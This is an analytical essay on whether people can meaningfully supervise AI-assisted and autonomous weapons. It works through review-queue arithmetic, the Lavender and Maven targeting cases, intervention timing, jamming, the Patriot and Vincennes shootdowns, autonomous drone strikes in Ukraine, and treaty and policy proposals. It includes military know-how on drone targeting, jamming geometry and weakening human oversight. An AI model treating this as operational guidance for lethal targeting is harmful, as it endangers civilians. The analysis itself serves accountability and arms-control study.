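If a group of weapons generates 60 proposed strikes an hour and a person needs 90 seconds to judge each one, every hour brings 90 minutes of work, enough to occupy 1.5 people without a pause. Ninety seconds is also a short time for such a judgment. The Americans who followed Zemari Ahmadi's car in Kabul watched for eight hours and still mistook him for a lawful target.

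Two reviewers would seem to be enough, but proposals don't arrive at regular intervals, so some have to wait. For one reviewer, a standard model gives

average wait = time per review × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that the work takes up. The model assumes that proposals arrive at random and that some reviews take much longer than others. As u approaches 1, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the wait grows without limit.

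| Proposed strikes per hour | Share of one reviewer's time | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 1.5 minutes |
| 30 | 75% | 4.5 minutes |
| 36 | 90% | 13.5 minutes |
| 38 | 95% | 28.5 minutes |
| 40 or more | 100% or more | The queue keeps growing |

Going from 30 proposals an hour to 38 adds about a quarter to the work but makes the average wait more than six times as long. With 60 proposals an hour and two reviewers sharing one queue, the average wait is just under two minutes. A third reviewer would cut it to about 14 seconds, but each reviewer would be idle half the time. That idle time keeps the delay short, though an army under pressure to save staff may see it as waste.

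When a person must approve each strike, a long queue delays strikes. This protects civilians as long as the reviewer looks at a current image when she reaches each case, since a truck that carried soldiers 13 minutes ago may now carry someone else. But commanders will be tempted to shorten each review. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 60 of the hour's proposals in 20 minutes.

Supervised weapons strike without waiting for approval, so there is often no backlog to show that the supervisor is falling behind. If the weapons select 60 targets in an hour, a supervisor who takes 90 seconds per target can check at most 40 of them, and the other 20 strikes go ahead unchecked. Even if she made no mistakes, she would miss about a third of the wrongful strikes, assuming they were spread evenly. These misses are in addition to any caused by too little time within a single engagement.

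### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

Accounts of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, suggest how a military might deal with such a workload. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the system had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. One source told him that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp". This source reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male (extract in Longreads, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported that, according to the sources, the list had at one point contained as many as 37,000 people and Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90 per cent accurate. The sources were unnamed, and Fortune said it could not verify their accounts.

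The IDF, Israel's military, rejected this description in a statement to the Guardian. It said Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists. It also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures required a separate assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target.

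These accounts conflict over what Lavender is, but less directly over how long people spent on each target. The IDF described what its rules require, without saying how long the examinations took, while the source described what he or she did. Records of when officers opened and approved each file would help settle the question, but they are not public. The figure of twenty seconds is therefore one anonymous person's estimate of his or her own practice, not a measured average for the whole army.

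If the estimate is right, what the source checked matters as much as how quickly the source checked it. If 90 per cent accuracy means that one in ten people on the list was not a militant, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 non-militants. Checking that a target is male can catch only the women among them. An officer could spend ten minutes on that check and still approve the bombing of a male aid worker whom the system had mistaken for a fighter.

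The number of targets alone does not explain such short checks. Reviewing 37,000 people for half an hour each would take 18,500 hours, or about 46 days for 50 officers working eight hours a day. In practice they would need longer, because people move and intelligence goes out of date. The Conversation cites an Israeli intelligence officer's reported remark that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", which may have been true at the pace the army wanted. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that hurried reviews probably resulted from automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue.

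As +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* points out, Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons. People had to approve the strikes, so they had the power to wait, but if the source's account is accurate, some officers made little use of that power.

### A thousand targets in a day in Iran

The United States used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times as many as was possible before Maven, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. That averages about one target every 86 seconds.

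The 86 seconds is the average gap between targets across the whole force, so it doesn't measure the same thing as Lavender's 20 seconds. One person reviewing every target throughout that day would have had at most 86 seconds for each on average, while 50 people working in parallel could have spent 72 minutes on each. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed the targets.

Much of the review may also have taken place before the war. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* notes that the forces were working from a long-standing US Central Command target list, so planners could have studied some of those sites for months. But a target can change after someone has checked it, and the Minab school was on the list because of outdated information. For a list of fixed sites, the useful figure is the time since someone last checked each one.

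The pace later slowed to between 300 and 500 targets a day, or one every three to five minutes. By then staff had presumably used up much of the prepared list and had to find new targets. Reviewers may therefore have been under more pressure than on the first day, but the average pace isn't enough to tell.

According to an opinion article on the Kurdish news site Rudaw, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which makes Maven, said that 50 to 100 analysts took six months to prepare 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that one person did the equivalent in two weeks for the Iran war. By those figures, and assuming a 40-hour week, the work per target fell from at least 52 hours to about five minutes.

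That comparison comes from someone selling the software, and it doesn't show how much time people spent judging whether targets were lawful. Analysts in 2003 probably spent many of those hours finding coordinates, copying data between systems and preparing documents. If software took over only that work, analysts could now spend longer on legal judgment than before. But that one person spent at most five minutes on each target on average, including any legal judgment. If nobody else reviewed the targets, that would be very little time to find out whether a building had become a school.

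Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran. To assess the human review, outsiders would need to know how many reviewers there were, how long they spent on each target, what they looked at and how many targets they rejected. The number rejected would be especially useful, because a reviewer who rejects none of 1,000 targets either has an extraordinarily accurate list or isn't really checking it.

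### Sending people only the doubtful cases

One reply to these calculations is that people don't need to see every target, because the weapon could handle clear cases itself and refer the rest to a person. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical operations, proposes a similar approach for aircraft teams, in which the human no longer pilots continuously but sets goals and limits, handles exceptions and authorises actions.

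Referral could save a great deal of work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group of weapons identifies 1,000 possible targets in a day and is wrong about 50 of them. It refers the 100 cases with the lowest confidence scores. At 90 seconds each, these take two and a half hours to review instead of 25 hours for the full 1,000. The 100 cases include 30 of the 50 mistakes, so the software is fairly good at noticing its own doubt. If the reviewers catch 80 per cent of the mistakes they see, then

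share of mistakes stopped = P(referred, given a mistake) × P(stopped, given referred) = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

The software scored the other 20 mistakes as clear cases, so they never reach a person, and even perfect reviewers would stop only 60 per cent of all the mistakes.

Some of the most dangerous mistakes are likely to be in that group of 20. A low score can reveal that a detector is unsure whether a blurred shape is a truck. But a truck full of fleeing civilians that matches the target profile will get a high score, because the score measures only whether it is the right kind of truck. The sign-reading models that Kargaran and colleagues tested had a similar weakness, since they rarely returned a blank when they failed.

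The weapon could also simply hold fire in doubtful cases. In the example, a weapon that never struck a doubtful target would avoid all 30 mistakes in the referred group, while the reviewers would let six through. The reviewers mainly allow many of the 70 lawful strikes that the weapon would otherwise have abandoned. That may be valuable to the army, but it does not make civilians safer than holding fire would. Reviewers could best protect civilians by checking for mistakes the weapon makes with confidence, but this system does not send them those cases.

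Designers can reduce the problem by basing referrals on more than the software's confidence. A weapon could refer any target near a school, any vehicle with writing on it, or any case in which two separately trained models disagree. These rules work only for problems that someone has anticipated. Nobody at Fort Campbell needed a rule for civilians without tags, but a real town would have many of them.

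An army could also have people review a random sample of the cases the software is confident about. If they checked 100 of the remaining 900 each day, they would see about two of the 20 hidden mistakes, or roughly 67 in a month. This would directly stop few wrongful strikes, but it would show where the software was failing and whether its confidence scores were reliable. It would also double daily reviewing time to five hours.

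Doubtful cases will probably take longer than average to review, since the easy ones have already been removed. At five minutes each, the 100 referrals would take more than eight hours. They are also likely to arrive together, because the same smoke or fog can confuse every weapon in an area at once. An enemy could make this worse by putting out decoys that look almost like tanks. If 30 of the referrals arrived within an hour, one reviewer would need two and a half hours to clear them.

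## Whether a supervisor can act in time: fast engagements and lost radio links

Even a supervisor with only one weapon to watch and no queue of targets may run out of time. A small attack drone can cross the last 300 metres to its target in under eight seconds, and enemy jamming can cut its radio link so that nobody can stop it. Air defence crews have had longer, from about a minute to seven minutes, and have still shot down friendly and civilian aircraft. Official inquiries found that those crews either lacked information that could have corrected the mistake or had it available and did not look at it.

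### Counting the seconds

For a drone flying straight at its target, the intervention time, from the supervisor's first view of the target to the last chance to stop the strike, is roughly

intervention time = distance ÷ speed − video delay − command delay − time to turn away

where the distance is how far the drone is from the target when it selects it. Suppose, as an illustration, that a drone flying at 40 metres per second selects a minibus 300 metres away. It will hit the minibus in 7.5 seconds. If the video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the supervisor, her command takes 0.2 seconds to get back, and the drone needs a second to swerve clear, she has 6.1 seconds.

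In that time she has to notice that something is wrong, read the word on the side of the minibus and decide what to do. Braking studies give a rough idea of how long noticing takes. Marc Green's review of them, *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000), estimates about 0.7 seconds for drivers who expect a signal, 1.25 seconds for a common signal such as the brake lights of the car in front, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise. A supervisor who has watched the weapon pick lawful targets all day is more like the surprised driver. A practised reader takes about a quarter of a second per word, so half a second is a fair allowance for finding and reading one. The two seconds allowed for deciding are a guess.

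| Illustrative example | Local radio link | Satellite link |
|---|---|---|
| Time from selection to impact | 7.5 s | 7.5 s |
| Video and command delays | 0.4 s | 2.0 s |
| Turning away | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Intervention time | 6.1 s | 4.5 s |
| Noticing | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Finding and reading the word | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Deciding | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Time to spare | 2.1 s | 0.5 s |

These are averages, and people are sometimes slower. If the time the supervisor takes is normally distributed, with a mean of four seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, she will be too late about 8 per cent of the time over the local link and 37 per cent over the satellite link. Neither figure includes time to ask a colleague or take a second look.

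The table also assumes that she can read the word as soon as she looks. With the wide-angle camera in the earlier example, the word becomes legible only 0.6 seconds before impact, but the link and the turn alone take 1.4 seconds. With the tenfold zoom she has a good chance, so in this example the lens matters more than her reaction time.

### Why a ship's gun can outpace its supervisor

Suppose a missile is flying at a warship at 680 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound, and the ship's radar detects it 5 kilometres away. The missile would arrive in 7.4 seconds. A sailor supervising the ship's automatic gun has about as long to intervene as the drone's supervisor, yet navies have accepted such guns for decades with little objection.

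The main reason is that the sailor has much less to judge. A missile is a military objective by nature, and no civilian object flies at a ship at twice the speed of sound. The gun's target profile can use speed, height and direction, which radar measures well, and the sailor doesn't have to read writing or interpret gestures. There are also usually no civilians on the open sea around a warship in combat. The drone's detector, however, cannot measure the facts that decide the minibus's legal status.

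A mistaken stop is also far worse on the ship, where it could kill the crew, than over the road, where it usually means losing one chance to destroy a vehicle.

The most useful decision comes earlier, when a sailor chooses whether to switch the gun to automatic. Switching is sound only while nothing but a lawful target could match the profile. It is riskier near an airport or under a busy air route, and more so if the system also fires at things that fly no faster than an ordinary aircraft. American air defence crews worked in those conditions in 1988 and 2003.

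### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot system fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. It has semi-automatic and automatic modes, according to an army psychologist's account published by the think tank CNAS (2017). During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado, which was descending to land in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, heading straight at them. They queried it with IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio system through which friendly aircraft automatically answer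 a coded signal. They had about one minute to decide, and when they got no answer, they fired.

The software had mislabelled the Tornado because its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered those from all over the world and were so broad that a jet coming in to land could fit them. The jet's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for another IFF mode that every coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had no wide view of the surrounding air traffic.

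The British board of inquiry thought that waiting would probably have corrected the error, because the software would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed that a missile was aimed at them, and the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little training in recognising false alarms. They had a minute, eight times as long as the drone's flight in the example above, but they had no picture of the aircraft, and the one check they made gave the same result as it would have for a real missile.

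US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British findings are consistent with that. If the crew followed its rules and still killed two allies, the main fault probably lies in the rules, the software and the training.

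On 2 April 2003 a Patriot missile killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, after the system classified his F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. More than 20 months later, the military released findings that traced the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004).

### Rare errors in a sky full of friends

American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent were mistakes. These figures come from *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory review of how people and machine worked together in the system.

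Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee. Patriot units shot down two aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. But there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged, so even errors this rare made up a large share of the times it fired.

If crews held fire on other false missile symbols, an even larger share of the symbols was false. A crew who knew that perhaps one symbol in five was a friend would have had good reason to spend the whole minute checking whether this one was. But Hawley found that operational tests had already exposed the classification problem and that operators' training had not covered it. The general who commissioned the review said operators had an "absolute trust in automation".

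The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for Iraq. If dozens of missiles are arriving and few friendly aircraft are flying, a crew that stops to question each symbol will lose its battery. In Iraq, nine missiles arrived in a month, so crews could have questioned more of what they saw. The board recommended giving operators more control, but it also found that the IFF system had performed very poorly and that Patriot batteries could be "very much alone". More control without better information would have left an operator in much the same position as the crew that shot down the Tornado.

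Both reviews called for changes in training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported on a US Army briefing, which found that officers had spent 12 years preparing mainly for ballistic missiles and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had declined. Ten years after the invasion, DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, still considered Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements.

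Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much. Over 25 years, engineers had automated work that crews used to do by hand, until the crews' main job was to supervise the machine. The army kept training them in routine drills, which did not prepare them to judge when the machine was wrong.

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had tracked the aircraft correctly, but the crew misreported what it showed.

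The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reports that seven minutes and five seconds passed between the ship's first detection of the airliner and the decision to fire. The captain, William Rogers, heard of a possible threat about four minutes before he made that decision. For most of that time he was directing a gun battle with Iranian small boats, and one of his guns was out of action. His air defence officer wanted to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but Rogers waited because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it. Once the aircraft came within ten miles, he had less than a minute to decide.

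The crew's first mistake was to identify the airliner as an F-14 fighter. An operator had pointed his IFF query at Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and military aircraft used, and received a code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14s. The query did not follow the airliner automatically after take-off, so the operator had to move it by hand. The investigators thought the code might have come from a military aircraft on the ground. It appeared only once, early on, but the air defence team went on believing they were tracking a fighter.

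In the last minute or so, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The ship's recordings show that it was climbing, and his own console would have shown this. The air defence officer passed the report to the captain without checking the console in front of him. The captain's large screen could not show altitude in real time. A medical team suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story rejects data that contradict it. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, similarly blamed stress and "unconscious distortion of data", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

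Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, because the aircraft was still heading for the ship, had left a military airfield and had not answered warnings. Crowe may be right about the captain, who had only seconds left by then. But the team had been tracking the aircraft for several minutes, and throughout that time its steady climb along a civilian air route was evidence against an attack.

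The crew of another American ship, the frigate USS Sides, was not fighting the small boats and identified the same aircraft as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*. If that account is right, the available data were good enough for a calmer crew to judge correctly in the same few minutes.

The US military's investigators did not have the airliner's flight recorder or wreckage. The conclusions that Rogers acted reasonably and that Iran bore most of the responsibility came from his own chain of command, which had an interest in reaching them. The timings and altitudes are much more reliable because they come from recordings that contradict the crew's testimony.

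Crowe recommended redesigning the displays so that vital information stood out, and studying whether the large screen could show if an aircraft was climbing or descending. An arrow pointing up beside the airliner's symbol would have shown the captain at a glance that the plane was climbing, contrary to the petty officer's report.

In both the Tornado and the Vincennes cases, a person had to approve firing and did so mistakenly. The crews had few of the difficulties that a drone's supervisor has in reading painted words and hand signals. The first crew only had to tell an aeroplane from a missile, and the second an airliner from a fighter.

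### How jamming removes the supervisor

A drone's operator normally receives video and sends commands by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so at the drone

jamming strength ÷ command strength = (jammer's power ÷ operator's power) × (distance to operator ÷ distance to jammer)²

If the two transmitters are equally powerful and the drone is 10 kilometres from its operator and 500 metres from the jammer, the noise reaching the drone is 400 times as strong as the commands. Real links can tolerate some jamming by switching frequencies or using directional antennas, but contact often fails near the target because armies put jammers beside the things they want to protect. The link is therefore weakest during the final approach, when a supervisor would have the best view of a civilian marker.

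A transmitter near the target jams the commands sent to a drone more easily than the video sent back, because the video receiver is with the operator. If the video and commands travel on separate links, a supervisor may still see a strike that she can no longer stop. Hills and buildings can block both signals as the drone descends.

Russia and Ukraine have mostly dealt with lost radio links by letting software finish an attack that a person began. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that until recently both countries used machine vision on a large scale only to hold a target that an operator had chosen. A drone used this way is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selects the target, but nobody can cancel the strike once the link fails. Ukrainian developers have reached a lock-on range of 2 kilometres. A drone flying at 40 metres per second takes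 50 seconds to cover that distance, long enough for a soldier to surrender or for a family to walk up to a parked truck.

### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 New Scientist reported that drones had killed soldiers without anyone choosing the target. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, described a test about two years earlier in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they found. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which relays the report with the caution "if true", says two Russian soldiers died.

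Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, a Ukrainian summary of the same article, reported that the drones lost contact with their operator after entering the area. The developers said that destroyed equipment and dead soldiers were found there afterwards. If so, nobody watched the attack, and the claim that the drones killed these soldiers is inferred from what was found later. Artillery or a piloted drone could have killed them, since the area was heavily fought over. The date is also uncertain, because the summary places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but the best-known one around Bakhmut was in 2023, three years before the article.

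Kokhanovskyy had first-hand knowledge, and such a test quite plausibly took place because the necessary technology existed. But he sells drones and thinks Ukraine should relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Without video, recovered software or a military record, his account is reasonable evidence that the test happened but weaker evidence of what the drones did.

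The software apparently made no attempt to tell soldiers from civilians. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). Someone therefore had to make that distinction when choosing the area, because the drones had no instructions that would have spared a farmer who had stayed behind. If no civilians were left there, the lack of a supervisor may have endangered only enemy soldiers, though it still removed any chance for them to surrender.

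### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

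Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of that drone and of other Molniya drones, a cheap Russian type that looks like a model aeroplane. They concluded that an operator had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and that it was meant to find a propane tank there by itself. Their evidence is much stronger for some parts of this account than for others.

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
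|---|---|---|
| The drones carried a computer that could run recognition software | Reporters photographed Nvidia Jetson Orin modules in two of the drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were | Firm |
| Nobody was steering them | The drones had cameras but no control antennas, and the group of about six sent no radio signals | Strong, though it depends on Ukrainian examiners |
| The software had learned to recognise propane tanks | Officials described code and terrain images from an unencrypted module | Plausible, and outside experts could check it if they had the code |
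| The fatal drone selected a tank on its final approach | Investigators inferred this from the hardware and code | Likely, but nobody outside the drone saw it happen |
| It exploded early because it failed to get round a building | Investigators reconstructed its last moments | Least certain, since damage or a navigation fault could also explain it |

According to Meduza's summary, the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The two drones that reporters saw had failed to explode. They are good evidence of how this type of weapon works, but they cannot show what the fatal drone's camera recorded in its last seconds. Ukraine has an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians, but Nvidia's confirmation makes the central finding about the hardware hard to dismiss.

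The software was apparently searching for tanks, and the three people died because the drone missed. The evidence fits this account better than the common description of the strike as a machine choosing to kill people. Even perfect recognition would not have made the attack lawful. A propane tank at a city petrol station is a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to military action, which the software could not determine from the tank's shape. Whoever sent the drone there made that judgment, or failed to make it, before launch.

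A supervisor with a working link might have seen people nearby or steered the drone away from the building. But nothing in the reports suggests that the people who chose a petrol station in a city as the target would have stopped the attack to protect its customers. As at the Mariupol theatre, the attackers may not have been willing to spare civilians.

When an attack drone flies without contact, the army that launched it may never find out that it hit civilians, and so may never correct the software. The drone usually destroys itself, and the enemy usually gets the wreckage. Castellanos-Jankiewicz goes further, arguing that nobody can verify what such drones saw or targeted, even afterwards. That is too strong, since the drones that failed to explode in Zaporizhzhia still held their code and maps. A weapon could also store its last images in a protected recorder like those on airliners.

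### Slowing down, turning back or giving up

Designers can give the supervisor more time by slowing the drone. At 20 metres per second instead of 40, the drone in the first example takes 15 seconds to cover the last 300 metres. The supervisor's spare time over the local link rises from 2.1 seconds to 9.6, which is enough for a second look.

The drone is also exposed to enemy fire for twice as long. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) of being shot down in each second of its approach. At full speed it survives 68 per cent of the time (0.95^7.5), and at half speed 46 per cent of the time (0.95^15). The army would need about 50 per cent more drones to make the same number of hits. Some drones cannot slow down that much. A quadcopter can hover, but a fixed-wing drone like the Molniya falls if it flies too slowly.

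A drone that has lost its link to jamming has to move back until the commands get through. Slowing down doesn't restore the link, and circling over the target doesn't help much because the drone stays close to the jammer. In the jamming example, suppose the link still works when the noise is up to 100 times as strong as the commands, and the operator, drone and jammer are in a line. The drone regains contact about 950 metres from the jammer, so it must retreat some 450 metres, which takes 11 seconds at 40 metres per second. It can then send the supervisor a stored picture of the target and wait for her answer.

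The return flight takes another 11 seconds, again without contact. A truck driving at 50 kilometres an hour would cover about 300 metres during the two flights, plus however far it went while she was deciding. The drone would have to find it again and might pick the wrong truck. This remedy therefore suits parked vehicles and buildings much better than moving traffic. It also uses battery power and warns the enemy that a drone is nearby.

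Abandoning the attack when contact is lost is usually the safest rule for civilians, but it can make attacks much less effective. If jamming cuts the link to 70 of every 100 drones before they attack, only 30 can strike, and the army needs more than three times as many drones for the same effect. The rule also lets the enemy protect any target by putting a jammer next to it, and defeating jammers is one of the main reasons for making drones autonomous. A drone that abandons its attack still has to come down somewhere with its explosives, so designers need a way to disarm it or bring it home.

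An army can reduce that disadvantage by making the rule depend on the target. A drone hunting enemy radars in an area without civilians could continue after losing contact, for much the same reasons that a ship's gun may fire before its supervisor has time to think. A drone hunting trucks on a public road would turn back. Kokhanovskyy's current project is closer to the radar case. According to Small Wars Journal, he is building a battery of 64 autonomous drones to intercept targets in the air, with a person involved only at the last step.

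Another remedy is to avoid radio. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them, which carries video and commands that jammers cannot block. The operator keeps control until impact, but the fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag or break. If it breaks, the drone again needs a rule for what to do without contact. The drones in Zaporizhzhia had neither an antenna nor a cable, so their operators could not control or stop them after launch.

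## Rules and designs meant to keep human judgment effective

Since 2021 the ICRC has sought a treaty limiting autonomous weapons, but none exists. The drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia would have broken almost all of the proposed limits, because its software was apparently searching for a civilian type of object, its operators sent it into a city, and nobody could call it back. Current rules largely let armies decide how much a supervisor must be able to see and do, and little testing has been published on the designs that might help supervisors.

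### The limits the Red Cross proposes

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban any autonomous weapon whose user cannot understand, predict and explain how it works and what it will do. It names weapons that use machine learning, and some swarms, as likely examples. A strict reading would cover many of the image detectors now used on drones. A developer could reply that a detector whose settings no longer change produces the same output for the same picture every time, so an army can test it on thousands of pictures and learn how often it fails. Such tests let the army predict how the detector will perform without being able to explain how it works, but only in conditions that resemble the tests. The ICRC's case is stronger against software that keeps learning after activation, because that software changes after the army has tested it.

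The treaty would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. A draft clause in the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) covers any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This would ban a weapon that finds a soldier by his body heat, but not one that finds tanks, even though it kills their crews. The ICRC also worries that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of anti-personnel versions.

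All other autonomous weapons could strike only military objectives by nature, within a set area, for a set time and a set number of times. They could strike only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. A person would have to be able to supervise and intervene "to the maximum extent feasible". Where that is not feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or disable itself.

Limits on area and time reduce the chance that a civilian ever meets the weapon. If civilian vehicles that match the target profile turn up at random, at a rate of λ per square kilometre per hour, and the weapon searches an area A for a time T, then

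P(at least one civilian match) = 1 − e^(−λAT)

With an invented rate of 0.02, the limits make a large difference:

| Area searched | Time active | Chance of at least one civilian match |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 6 hours | 70% |
| 10 km² | 1 hour | 18% |
| 2 km² | 30 minutes | 2% |

The limits also make the supervisor's job easier. In an area that should be empty, she only has to notice that someone who might be a civilian has arrived, which takes far less local knowledge than working out which trucks on a busy road are carrying families. The ICRC therefore uses supervision mainly as a backup for the other precautions.

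An army that followed this list could not use autonomous weapons in most urban fighting, and the list rules out some attacks that Wood would allow. A weapon can make mistakes even with military objectives by nature, such as tanks, because children climb on abandoned ones and crews climb out of working ones to surrender. Compliance would also be hard to check, because a software update could widen a target profile after inspectors had left.

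The ICRC's main precedent is the landmine. Rules adopted in 1996 relied on measures such as fencing and monitoring to protect civilians. In 1997 most states decided that these were not enough for mines set off by people, and banned them. This gives some reason to doubt that monitoring a dangerous weapon makes it safe. But a mine can lie in the ground for decades after soldiers leave, while a small drone's battery runs out the same day. The ICRC also thinks bans work best before a weapon spreads, as with blinding lasers. If Kokhanovskyy's account of the Bakhmut test is right, it may already be too late to ban weapons that hunt people before they spread.

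### Why speed is not an excuse

Some weapons strike so quickly that nobody can intervene. The ICRC argues that a weapon's speed does not excuse an army from taking a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. Attackers must take all feasible precautions, including in their choice of weapon, so what was feasible depends on every weapon they could have used in that attack. If a slower or piloted weapon could have carried out the attack and given someone time to prevent civilian harm, the law may require the attacker to choose it. The same reasoning can apply to a choice between two autonomous weapons.

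Suppose a commander wants to destroy a truck parked in a village with no air defences, and has both a fast drone and one that can hover. Hovering has almost no military disadvantage there, so if he sends the fast drone and it kills a family that a supervisor could have spotted, he cannot use its speed as an excuse. He has a much better excuse if an anti-aircraft gun beside the truck would shoot down most hovering drones, because military considerations help determine which precautions are feasible. The speed of a ship's gun is even easier to justify, since no slower weapon would stop an incoming missile.

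The argument is weaker against an army that has bought only fast weapons, because that army can truthfully say it had no alternative when it fought. The ICRC responds that designers must let users monitor a weapon, intervene and deactivate it in time. But it acknowledges that states disagree about which design requirements follow from existing law, which is one reason it wants a treaty.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

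The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States told a United Nations expert group in 2018 that no fixed level suits every case, and that the appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare, the setting and even the function within one weapon. A commander can exercise that judgment when deciding to launch, so a weapon that nobody watches afterwards could comply.

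Other parts of the directive are more specific. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, or else break off or ask for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. These requirements help give a supervisor the time and means to stop a strike. They do little to help the supervisor understand the scene, since an operator who understands the weapon may still know little about the town it is attacking.

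The directive also shows where the Pentagon trusts supervision most. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attack are exempt if they do not select people as targets. Supervisors of these exempt weapons rarely have to interpret contextual cues.

President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the policy within 90 days, but no new version had appeared by late September, according to Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026).

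### What states agreed in Geneva

International talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 its expert group adopted a report containing elements of a possible agreement. These define a lethal autonomous weapon as one capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system" (quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026)). Because the definition depends on what the weapon can do, it seems to include supervised weapons. An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), explicitly included weapons for which a human sets the target parameters.

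EJIL: Talk! points out that the definition could also cover a network in which one machine's sensor finds the target, another checks it and a third attacks. The machines filling these roles may change from one strike to the next. A supervisor of such a network would need to see the picture that triggered the strike, which may not come from the weapon she is watching.

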